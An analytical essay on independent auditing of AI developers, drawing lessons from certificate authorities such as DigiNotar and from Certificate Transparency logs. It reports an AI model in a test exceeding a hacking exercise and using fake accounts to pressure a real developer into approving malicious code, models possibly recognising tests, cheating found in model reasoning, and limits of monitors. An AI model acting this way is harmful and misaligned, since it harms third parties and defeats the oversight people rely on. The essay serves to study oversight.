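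The new analysis also shifted some of the blame to Anthropic, which said it had probably made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out some training exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries, and called this a mistake. The admission is fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent one. But nobody outside the company could have forced Anthropic to make it, or could tell what else it might have admitted.

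Anthropic has published its two accounts and the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. As of 23 November, more than ten weeks after Anthropic announced the agreement, METR's public list of updates included no report on the investigation. METR had said a full inquiry could take this long. Until METR reports, relying parties have only Anthropic's own detailed account of its conduct.

### Harm that a judge cannot undo

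These incidents suited a judge fairly well because the damage was limited. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, the affected organisations could change their stolen passwords, and Anthropic could compensate them. Although nobody can make copied data secret again, a court can at least put a price on the loss.

Asokan's work on exchange makes this limit more precise. A third party can guarantee a fair outcome if it can generate the missing item itself, as when its countersignature on a contract replaces Bob's signature. Otherwise the cheated party may get only proof of the cheating to use in a later dispute. If an AI system helped someone start a deadly epidemic, Judy could not replace what the victims had lost, and many of them would not live to receive compensation.

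Deterrence also weakens when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. If a developer is worth $100 billion and the chance of detection is 5%, the expected penalty is at most $5 billion, however great the harm. A large enough disaster could also destroy the records, or the courts. A judge is therefore a reasonable safeguard against harm that someone can repair or pay for, but a poor one against catastrophe.

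Defenders of auditing can reply that regular audits make a later judge more effective. An auditor who visits before anything has gone wrong can check that the logs are complete, keep fingerprints of them, and test whether the alarms work. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's regular reviews of the company's risk reports also give a later judge a dated record of what Anthropic claimed about its models.

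Developers could also settle the terms of an investigation in advance. In Asokan's protocol, the first message names the third party, so Alice and Bob cannot argue later about whom to call. Anthropic was still negotiating with METR when it disclosed the incidents, and it announced the agreement only in September. A standing agreement could name the investigator, list the records it will receive and let people other than the developer request an investigation. These terms would improve the evidence and raise the chance of detection, but they would not make irreversible harm easier to repair. To prevent such harm, an auditor's findings must be able to stop a test or a release before the damage happens.

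## When a third party reduces the trust needed and when it only moves it

An auditor who can stop a release protects the public only if depending on that auditor is safer than depending on the developers. One reason to share an auditor is that it reduces the number of judgements of trust. Suppose ten relying parties, such as hospitals and insurers, want to know whether to believe the safety claims of six developers. If each of the ten judges each of the six, they need 60 judgements. If they share one auditor, the ten have to trust the auditor and the six have to trust it with their secrets, which makes 16. With *m* relying parties and *n* developers, the number falls from *m* × *n* to *m* + *n*, so the reduction grows as more of them take part.

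The relying parties still reach 60 conclusions, but if the auditor fails, all 60 fail together. Suppose each separate judgement has a 5% chance of being wrong and the mistakes are independent. On average, three of the 60 will be wrong, and the chance that all of them are is practically zero. Now suppose the shared auditor has a 1% chance of a fault that ruins all its work, such as a corrupt director or a test that misses what it should detect. The average falls to 0.6 wrong conclusions, but there is a 1% chance that all 60 are wrong. Ten hospitals that rely on the same report also lose the chance that the other nine might notice one hospital's misjudgement of a model and warn it, so they may discover an error only through an accident.

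Assuming that hospitals make mistakes independently makes the arrangement without an auditor look better than it is, since ten hospitals that read the same system card will probably make the same mistake. The figure of 16 assumes that the auditor checks the facts. If the auditor accepts a developer's claims without checking them, a lie by that developer still deceives all ten hospitals. The original 60 dependencies remain and the auditor adds 16 more, for a total of 76.

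### The cost that designers leave out

Szabo (2001), in *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes*, argued that anyone who writes a trusted third party into a protocol adds a weakness that someone must then repair by other means. The repair is the expensive part, because a third party always needs staff and controls to keep them honest, whereas software costs little to copy and computing keeps getting cheaper. Designers can easily overlook this cost because the protocol itself looks simple and cheap.

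Szabo's main example was the certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites. He had worked on building one. By his account, Verisign, the most popular authority, charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the security software cost users a few dollars. Applying for a certificate took far longer than setting up the software, and the authority's identity checks were more vulnerable to attack than the cryptography.

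He also supported a proposal by Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others to replace "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". "The public trusts the auditor" then becomes "the public is vulnerable to the auditor", which is close to Gollmann's point about trusted components.

Szabo advised designers to list exactly what they expect each third party to do, estimate the cost and risk of each task, and design the rest of the protocol around the result. He would leave a weakness alone if the attack it allows is not a serious threat. SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, works this way. No authority vouches for the remote computer, so an attacker could impersonate it the first time someone connects, but Szabo knew of no case in which anyone had used this weakness to spy on an SSH user.

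Szabo's own essay contains much of the best reply. He accepted that the economy depends on companies such as Visa and Underwriters Laboratories, which let strangers deal with each other, and that a third party that deserves its reputation saves its customers research. Checking one specialised institution can also cost less than checking every party separately. Suppose ten relying parties each need to examine six developers, and a competent examination costs $1 million. Separate examinations would cost $60 million. One auditor could examine all six developers for $6 million, and the relying parties could spend another $10 million checking the auditor and still save $44 million.

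Szabo answered that the established institutions took a long time to develop and rarely adapt well to a new kind of work, so a new field usually has to build its own at great expense. AI auditing is in that position. The reply also assumes that the relying parties spend the $10 million. Each benefits if the others pay for the checking, so each has a reason to leave it to them.

### DigiNotar

Certificate authorities are a test of both arguments. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser needs to confirm that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank. An authority checks who controls the site and signs a certificate that links the site's name to its key. Browser makers keep lists of authorities they accept. In 2011 a browser would normally accept a certificate for any site from any authority on its list, so choosing a careful authority did not protect a site owner from a careless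 one. *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail* (Markham, 2011) quotes a message in which Peter Gutmann concluded that the whole system was as weak as its weakest link.

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority founded in 1998 as a venture among notaries. Its certificates secured government services such as vehicle and real-estate registration, and browsers accepted them worldwide. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the official investigation, found that an intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network that held its certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first forged certificate on 10 July.

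The investigators identified at least 531 forged certificates. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, an interim report by Prins (2011), had listed the names on them, which included Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA and the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing. Someone used one of the Google certificates to intercept traffic between Google and its users. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, though this is only a rough guide to the number of people. Prins warned that the attacker could have read victims' stored email and used it to reset their passwords on other services. The victims were Google's users and had no dealings with DigiNotar.

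DigiNotar discovered the forged certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired an automatic test that had stopped working. It revoked those it found, hired a security firm and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem, but it did not tell the public. The news came out on 28 August through a Gmail user, who posted a warning from his Chrome browser on a support forum. This was 49 days after the first forgery and 40 days after DigiNotar learned of the break-in. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, a protection that most other site owners had no equivalent of.

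DigiNotar had missed the Google certificate because its systems held no record of it. Browsers could ask DigiNotar's server whether a certificate was still valid, but the server normally answered "good" for certificates it had no record of, as the technical standard of the time allowed. Markham, who worked at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote that he couldn't imagine anyone building a server that behaved like this. Fox-IT, the firm that carried out the investigation, had changed the server's behavior four days earlier.

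The intruder controlled all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers, and the company kept its logs on them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering, so nobody could rule out further forgeries, even where the logs looked clean. People could therefore no longer rely on any certificate from the affected servers, including the genuine ones. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

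### What the auditors had said

DigiNotar had passed its audits. In November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that its management system for issuing certificates "complies with the requirements" of two European standards. This certification was valid for three years, subject to yearly checks. The latest audit report was from March 2011, three months before the break-in. In September 2011, Prins found outdated software on the public web servers, no antivirus protection on the servers his team examined, and a weak password that gave access to every certificate server.

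None of this proves that the auditor did poor work. In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, a discussion that Schultze (2011) started among people concerned with Mozilla's list of authorities, Jean-Marc Desperrier gave three possibilities: the audit standard may have allowed major weaknesses, DigiNotar may have hidden them, or the auditor may have done a bad job. The public record does not show which is correct. In an earlier PricewaterhouseCoopers opinion on DigiNotar, de Bruijn (2008) had warned that errors or fraud could go undetected and that later changes could invalidate the conclusions.

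Dirkx (2012), in *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a review by the Dutch government's audit service, found that every government body involved had relied on DigiNotar's auditor, who in turn was accredited by another body. The regulator requested the audit report around August each year and had not yet asked for the March one when the scandal broke. Supervisors paid little attention to whether auditors examined the technology or mainly the management procedures, and audits were always announced in advance. The government did not know how many of DigiNotar's certificates each agency used.

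A specialised institution may be easier to police, but almost nobody policed DigiNotar. Each body trusted it because others did, as the free-rider problem predicts. The case supports Szabo's warning about hidden risk, but it also shows the limits of leaving a weakness alone. The attack on Iranian users was the kind of impersonation that certificates exist to prevent, and such impersonation was clearly a serious threat on the web.

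### Certificate Transparency

The repair left the authorities in place and made their certificates public. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe an experimental revision of the system, which works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends an advance version to one or more public logs.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits it to adding the certificate within a fixed period.
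3. The website presents the certificate and the timestamp to a visitor's browser, which can refuse any certificate that lacks one.
4. The log adds the certificate to its list and publishes a new signed fingerprint of the whole list.
5. Monitors, which anyone can run, download the new entries and look for certificates that a site's owner never requested.

The log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. It achieves this with a hash tree. With seven certificates, for example, the log computes a fingerprint of each and combines the fingerprints in pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6), leaving 7 over. It then combines 1–2 with 3–4 into a fingerprint for 1–4, and 5–6 with 7 into one for 5–7. Combining these two gives a single fingerprint called the root, which the log signs. A change to any certificate would change the root.

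To prove that certificate 4 is in the list, the log supplies the fingerprints of certificate 3, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–7. The checker computes the fingerprint of certificate 4 and combines it with that of 3, then with that of 1–2, then with that of 5–7. If the result matches the signed root, certificate 4 is in the log, and the checker doesn't need to download the other six certificates to confirm it.

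The fingerprints can also prove that the log's earlier entries have not changed. When the log held only four certificates, its root was the fingerprint for 1–4. Anyone who saved that root can combine it with the fingerprint for 5–7 and compare the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order.

These proofs are short because each fingerprint covers a whole branch of the tree. For a log with *n* entries, a proof that a certificate is present needs at most log₂ *n* fingerprints, rounded up, and a proof that earlier entries are unchanged needs at most one more. Proving that a certificate is present therefore takes at most 20 fingerprints for a million entries and 30 for a billion, which is less than a kilobyte at 32 bytes each. Monitors do more work because they must read every new entry.

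Under this system, browsers that required a timestamp would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's forged Google certificate unless it had one, and a timestamped certificate would have appeared in a public log where Google could see it. Laurie and colleagues calculate that if the log works correctly, someone can use a forgery for at most twice the log's fixed period before it becomes visible. With a one-day period, that would be at most two days instead of 49.

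The log records certificates but does not prevent or detect forgeries. Site owners have to watch it for forged certificates, and the certificate authority or the browser makers have to act when an owner finds one. The log's operator can also cheat by showing one list to Google and another to users in Iran, so Laurie and colleagues say that people must treat each log as a trusted third party. Two conflicting signed roots would prove that the operator had cheated, but only if someone compares them. Browsers can make this harder to do by requiring timestamps from several logs.

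The number of trusted parties matters less than what each can do unnoticed. Certificate Transparency adds to that number, since users now depend on the logs as well as the certificate authorities, but users are still better off. A log cannot certify a website, and if it misbehaves, its own signatures are evidence against it.

### Removing an authority

Visible errors are of little use if nobody can act on them. Google (2024) announced on 27 June that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large certificate authority. Its reasons were six years of compliance failures, broken commitments to improve and a lack of measurable progress after publicly disclosed incidents, not a break-in like DigiNotar's. Cloudflare gives the cut-off dates as 12 November 2024 for Chrome and 1 December for Mozilla.

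The logs made this sanction easier to impose. Google's *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that Chrome would use the log timestamps in certificates to decide which ones to reject, so as to limit disruption for existing customers. Older certificates could keep working, and Entrust could not evade the ban by backdating new ones, because the timestamps came from the logs. Google advised site owners to move to another authority as soon as they reasonably could, according to *Chrome's Entrust Certificate Distrust*.

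The Dutch government found it much harder to drop DigiNotar because it depended on the company so heavily. Dirkx reports that the government persuaded Microsoft to delay a planned update in the Netherlands by a week. Most of DigiNotar's remaining public certificates stayed valid until 1 November 2011, more than two months after the news broke, and the tax administration kept some even longer, with extra precautions.

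### Four conditions

The expected harm from relying on a third party depends roughly on how likely it is to make a serious error, how much harm the error does each day, and how many days pass before people stop relying on it. Those days are the time it takes to notice the error plus the time it takes to switch to someone else. This gives four conditions under which a third party reduces the trust needed. They are a synthesis of Szabo's argument and the history of certificates, not an established test.

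- **Its interests differ from those of the party it checks.** It is then less likely to make or hide errors in that party's favour.
- **Its powers are narrow.** A single error then does less harm.
- **Others can detect its errors.** They can then sound the alarm sooner.
- **Relying parties, or someone acting for them, can replace it.** They can then stop relying on it soon after the alarm.

DigiNotar did badly on all four counts. It had a commercial reason to keep quiet about the break-in to its systems, it could vouch for any website, outsiders took 49 days to notice, and the Dutch government needed months to finish replacing it. A third party that does this badly mainly moves trust rather than reducing how much is needed.

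The effect of making an auditor replaceable depends on who can replace it. If the developer can, the auditor has a reason to please the developer and becomes less reliable. Entrust's paying customers were website owners, who mostly wanted certificates that worked. Browser makers imposed the sanction, acting for the people who visited those websites. AI auditing has no equivalent of the browser makers yet, but large insurers or government buyers could take on that role by deciding whose audits they accept.

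The conditions can also conflict. Restricting an auditor to one narrow claim limits both the harm and the good it can do. An auditor that knows a developer's systems well may find more problems but also be harder to replace. Quick detection doesn't help when harm is irreversible, so the auditor's interests and skill matter more in those cases.

AI auditors currently seem weakest on the third condition. METR's formal powers, for example, are narrow, but an outsider who doubts its reading of the evidence Anthropic redacted cannot repeat the analysis.

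### A public log of AI audit findings

Laurie and colleagues point out that the logging mechanism could hold any kind of data. It could therefore be used for AI audits. An auditor would make one entry at the start, naming the developer, the model version and the claims to be checked, and another at the end with its finding. The developer could add a reply. If each entry included a fingerprint of the model, nobody could present a verdict on an old version as a verdict on the new one.

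If an audit ended without a reported result, for example because the developer used an exit clause, such a log would still show the audit's opening entry. Readers wouldn't know why the result was missing, since the auditor may have run out of time, but they could ask. Several such entries for one developer would be hard to explain away. The log would also show which adverse findings had received no reply.

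With an append-only log, auditors would build up a record that they could not edit after an accident. Schultze looked for DigiNotar's current audit in Mozilla's list and found no entry. Kathleen Wilson, who kept the list, explained that she had removed DigiNotar and had forgotten to copy the audit into both places when she put it back. An append-only log would have kept the original entry.

With a dependable record, relying parties could also penalise auditors. In the same discussion, Lucas Adamski suggested that Mozilla might reject an auditor's work for six months after an authority it had passed was compromised, for twelve months after a second case and permanently after a third. This would give auditors a reason to look harder, but it would also punish a careful auditor whose client made a bad change the week after the audit. Recording what the auditor examined, and when, would help relying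 parties tell such an auditor from a careless one.

Some findings would have to stay secret, at least temporarily. The auditor could log only a fingerprint of the finding and publish the text later, when anyone could check that the two matched. But even the log entry can reveal information. Certificate logs sometimes reveal website names that their owners had not made public, and an audit log could reveal that a developer has a new model. Delaying the entry would protect the secret, but it would also give the developer time to suppress the audit.

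The comparison with certificates is weakest on recognising errors. Google knows which certificates it requested, so it can spot a forgery at once. Nobody can recognise a wrong verdict of "safe enough to release" in the same way. A log would work best for specific claims, such as a model's score on a named test, because a second auditor with access could repeat the test and compare the results. A mistaken judgement about overall risk could stay in the log for years without anyone noticing.

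It would also need readers who act on what they find. A former auditor who signed himself Ian G told the Mozilla group that when Comodo, another authority, had a failure about two years earlier, its audit report had plainly stated the problem, but nobody had acted on it. Website owners have a reason to watch certificate logs because forged certificates hurt them directly. Insurers that cover harm from AI models would have a similar reason to read audit findings, since they would pay for what the auditor missed.

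## What the auditor can see and check

An honest auditor can miss a fault because the developer never showed it. An arbitrator can be misled in the same way. If Alice gives the lawyer a forged car title, he may pass it on to Bob in good faith. A careful lawyer would check the title against the vehicle registry, which Alice does not control. AI auditors have no comparable independent record. The developer controls the model, the documents, the staff and the logs, so an auditor who doubts one of them usually has to check it against another.

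Much of what outsiders know about what an AI auditor can see and check comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not quite negligible, risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from the models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was low. The review's appendix describes in unusual detail how METR tried to check what Anthropic told it.

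### The model

A developer could give the auditor a weaker model than the one it sells. It could train the test copy to do badly at only one dangerous task, or hide a tool or setting that makes the model stronger. The two versions can also differ without any intent to deceive. Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested an early version of Opus 4, and its results did not necessarily hold for the version that customers got.

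METR's main check was an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model to silently lose a relevant ability. Others were that Anthropic knew of no ability that only undisclosed tools or settings would bring out, and that METR's access let it match the best performance Anthropic had seen internally. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers or say which assumptions the company had confirmed. OpenAI answered a similar list about GPT-5, and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

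These answers are promises that a dishonest developer could also make. They are still useful, because a false answer to a specific question gives a later judge much better evidence than silence would. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew one was false could object.

An auditor can get some independent evidence of whether it tested the released model by repeating its tests on the public product. If the product does much better at a dangerous task, the auditor probably tested a weaker model. A worse result proves little, because the product's safeguards may be hiding what the model can do. The developer could provide more reliable evidence by publishing a fingerprint of the model and using secure hardware or a mathematical proof to show that the auditor tested the same one.

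A fingerprint would not determine which models the auditor should test. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release. An auditor who tested only products would not have seen it.

How well a model does on a test of ability also depends on the software around it. Anthropic had found that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. METR thought it plausible that the same model could reliably do hour-long programming tasks inside a very expensive system, such as one that took a vote over 1,000 attempts. METR did not think this made the model dangerous, partly because such systems are impractical.

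### The conditions of the test

Even with the right model, an evaluator can miss a dangerous ability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this a false negative and argue that better access makes it less likely. They divide access into what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the evaluator has.

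With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. If the model doesn't explain how to make a toxin, the evaluator may be unable to tell whether it doesn't know how or is refusing. The written reasoning helps, as does a version of the model that the developer has trained not to refuse. "Grey-box" access adds some of the numbers inside the model. "White-box" access provides all of them and lets the evaluator retrain the model, which can reveal abilities that questions alone do not.

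Time matters because it limits how many attempts an evaluator can make. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 100 attempts. An evaluator who can make only 100 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no success at all, while one who can make 500 has a chance of less than 1%. A tight deadline or a cap on the number of questions can therefore make a dangerous model appear safe. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

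More time also reduces false positives, in which evaluators overestimate a danger, because they can repeat a surprising test. But poor access weakens evidence that a model is safe much more than evidence that it is dangerous. An evaluator with three days and a chat window who sees the model carry out an attack has shown that it can. If the same evaluator sees nothing, a hospital or insurer has learned very little, and can't know how little unless the report describes the evaluator's access.

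The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. This may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but the code doesn't define these terms. Charnock and colleagues match them to three levels of access. They read best practice as black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. They read the state of the art as grey-box access with substantial information, which suits a large jump in ability. They read more innovative processes as white-box access with comprehensive information, which they would reserve for cases such as a step change in ability or a release that depends on the result.

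A test's settings can change its result as much as the auditor's access does. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. A test without internet access would have missed this behaviour, though it would also have spared the people affected. Switching off the safeguards is right for finding out what a model can do, but finding out what a customer could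 get it to do requires leaving them on.

The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested. If it was awareness, the improvement might disappear in real use.

Evaluators read a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested. METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and also exposed many cases of cheating. But in its review of the pilot report, METR warned that a model might learn to recognise tests without writing this down, and it considered Anthropic overconfident on this point. It suggested testing directly whether a model can tell an evaluation from real use, ideally after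 training it to do so. If the model still couldn't, evaluators would have more reason to believe their other results. Anthropic's August 2026 report still lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### The documents

The developer writes most of the documents an auditor reads and decides which ones to send. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that the sample was small, the questions were coarse, the framing could have affected the answers, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports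 that the model had automated any key field.

The public often reads a different document from the one the auditor reads. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of what Anthropic wrote in August 2026 about how much AI was speeding up its research. The public version, in which nothing was strictly false, put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

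A developer can let the auditor read both the full report and the public version and comment on the difference, as Anthropic did with METR in 2025. METR found the cuts to the pilot report fairly small. They concerned how Anthropic filtered its training data, how it trained its models and how one generation of models differed from the next. METR agreed that these details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut in the text. It asked for a summary of one set of cuts that mattered to its conclusions, and Anthropic added some of that information to the public report.

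This check works only for documents that the developer has handed over. An auditor can find others by asking for records of internal disagreement. METR received a draft review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, whose job was to criticise the report before outsiders did.

An accurate description of a safeguard can leave out where the safeguard doesn't run. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but The Next Web reports that they did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. An auditor who read about the filters and tested them on the public product could have found that they worked. To find the gap, someone would have had to list every way people could reach the model and check the filters' records for each.

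### The interviews and the logs

Employees can contradict a document if the auditor can reach the right ones and they feel free to talk. METR wanted to interview people who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist and so couldn't simply repeat them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR privately contact the volunteers and other employees. By the time METR published, it had managed to interview one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

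One interview is a weak check. Suppose that one in ten of the relevant employees knows that an answer is false and would say so. Interviewing one employee at random has a 10% chance of exposing it, and interviewing ten has a 65% chance. Volunteers are not a random sample, since people who fear for their jobs may not come forward. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage, but this was also the company's own statement.

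METR learned more from follow-up questions. Anthropic had first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This mattered because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which makes its reasoning much less useful to an evaluator. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR later attributed the mistake to miscommunication within the company. The mistake came to light because Anthropic investigated honestly, whereas a company that meant to deceive METR could have repeated its first answer.

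Logs are harder to explain away, but there are far too many to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's wider search of 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those, so the search depended on a Claude model's judgement of other Claude models' conduct.

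An auditor couldn't check such a search by reading a random sample of transcripts. If each of the four known incidents were in a single transcript, a sample of a million would have about a 1 in 120 chance of including any of them. The auditor could learn more by hiding invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. In 2025, METR similarly suggested that Anthropic test its monitors on incidents people had already identified and on models deliberately trained to misbehave. According to *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026 and found a number of new vulnerabilities. Such tests show whether the detection works, but not whether the developer has supplied all the logs.

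### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how many of these checks stand behind it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell them:

- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system.
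- **AAL-2** is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company as a whole.
- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, with fewer assumptions taken for granted and a fuller view of the company's systems and processes.
- **AAL-4** is the level at which the auditor can rule out deception by the company on any matter that would affect the conclusions.

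An honest, competent auditor could therefore give a lying developer a favorable AAL-2 report. The lower levels are still useful because they can catch the kinds of mistake METR found in the survey and the checklist. But an insurer that sees the word "audited" without the level might assume that the auditor had ruled out fraud, which no current audit of a frontier developer can do.

Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to confirm without the developer's help that the tested model is the one in use, that the logs are complete and that no other relevant model exists. Tools that let outsiders examine a model without seeing its secrets could do part of this, but Charnock and colleagues say they must first handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to run. Organisationally,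 there are too few auditors to keep up with companies that change their systems every week. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to pilot AAL-3 audits now and AAL-4 audits later.

### What METR's reviews could establish

METR had more access in its 2025 review than in any evaluation it had done before. It received the full risk report on 20 August, along with sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests and the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic provided further evidence on the accuracy of its monitors and on a deceptive persona it had seen in early versions of the model. METR also received estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, but could not verify them.

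Over the next two months, Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's criticisms. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine. Their confidentiality agreement let Anthropic inspect the review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes to it.

METR acknowledged that it had assumed Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". It also said that it had criticised Anthropic's argument rather than building its own case for or against the model's safety. A critic tends to focus on the risks that the argument covers. Anthropic's report set out nine ways in which a model might cause a catastrophe, and METR assessed those nine.

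In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's next sabotage report, which covered Opus 4.6, and again saw passages that the public did not. It wrote two reviews because Anthropic revised the report after the first. The review of the automated-research section followed in May. By August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic had raised its own rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

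In October 2026 Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that rating for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. They also saw examples that the company withheld from the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

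This agreement is much weaker than it sounds, because an argument from limited ability stops holding when the models improve, and Anthropic releases new ones every few months. The models' limited ability is also the part of the case that an outsider can best test alone, by giving the model hard tasks and seeing where it fails. For the rest, METR depended on Anthropic's account and was not convinced. Its review was light and based only on the company's internal report, so its criticism applies to the evidence Anthropic presented and does not show that the models were misaligned.

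Anthropic cut nothing from METR's October review but heavily redacted its November assessment, for which METR had far more access. An auditor with more access sees more confidential information that it can't publish, so the public can end up relying more on the auditor's word, even though the auditor has better evidence for it.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have real reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator who can retrain a model and examine its safety filters learns how to get past them, and a leak would give attackers that knowledge. Even grey-box access can reveal trade secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to the next word. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals to help with a cyberattack, and that an evaluator who works for several companies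 may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Supervising outsiders also takes time from staff who know the systems.

The worry about theft is realistic. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier that year and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The theft of a key to an unreleased model would have been more serious.

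Other industries have ways to address these concerns. Charnock and colleagues list accounts that expire automatically, limits on what each evaluator can open, records of every file accessed, and reading rooms on the company's premises. An evaluator can also run white-box tests through an interface without receiving the model's weights. In 2025 Anthropic at first shared its draft with only a small group within METR. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive for any auditor to read. That would keep the material secret, but the auditor would have to trust the summariser, which the developer could also influence.

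Anthropic adopted a version of the on-site approach on 15 October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication. This arrangement removes one of the main weaknesses of the October review, in which the reviewers had neither the access nor the freedom to publish.

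This access lets auditors look for documents instead of waiting for Anthropic to select them, but it doesn't establish what would count as enough evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

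When auditors work on the developer's equipment, the records that protect the company from a leak could also show it which files they have opened. A developer with something to hide would then know when the auditors were close to finding it. The access agreement could require that only the security team see those records, and only after a suspected leak.

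## Who chooses, pays and qualifies the auditor

An auditor with access to every file may still write a misleading report if it has a reason to please the developer. Cryptographers often assume that this kind of risk doesn't exist. In *Fair Exchange with a Semi-Trusted Third Party* (1997), Matthew Franklin and Michael Reiter describe a "semi-trusted" third party that may misbehave on its own but does not collude with either of the people it serves. It needs less trust than Trent does, because even if it is dishonest, it can't learn either side's secrets as long as it acts alone.

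### An exchange that depends on non-collusion

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a secret code that the other wants, such as the key to an encrypted document. Each already holds a fingerprint of the other's code and can use it to recognise the right one. The protocol splits each code into two parts. A simplified version with four-digit codes works like this:

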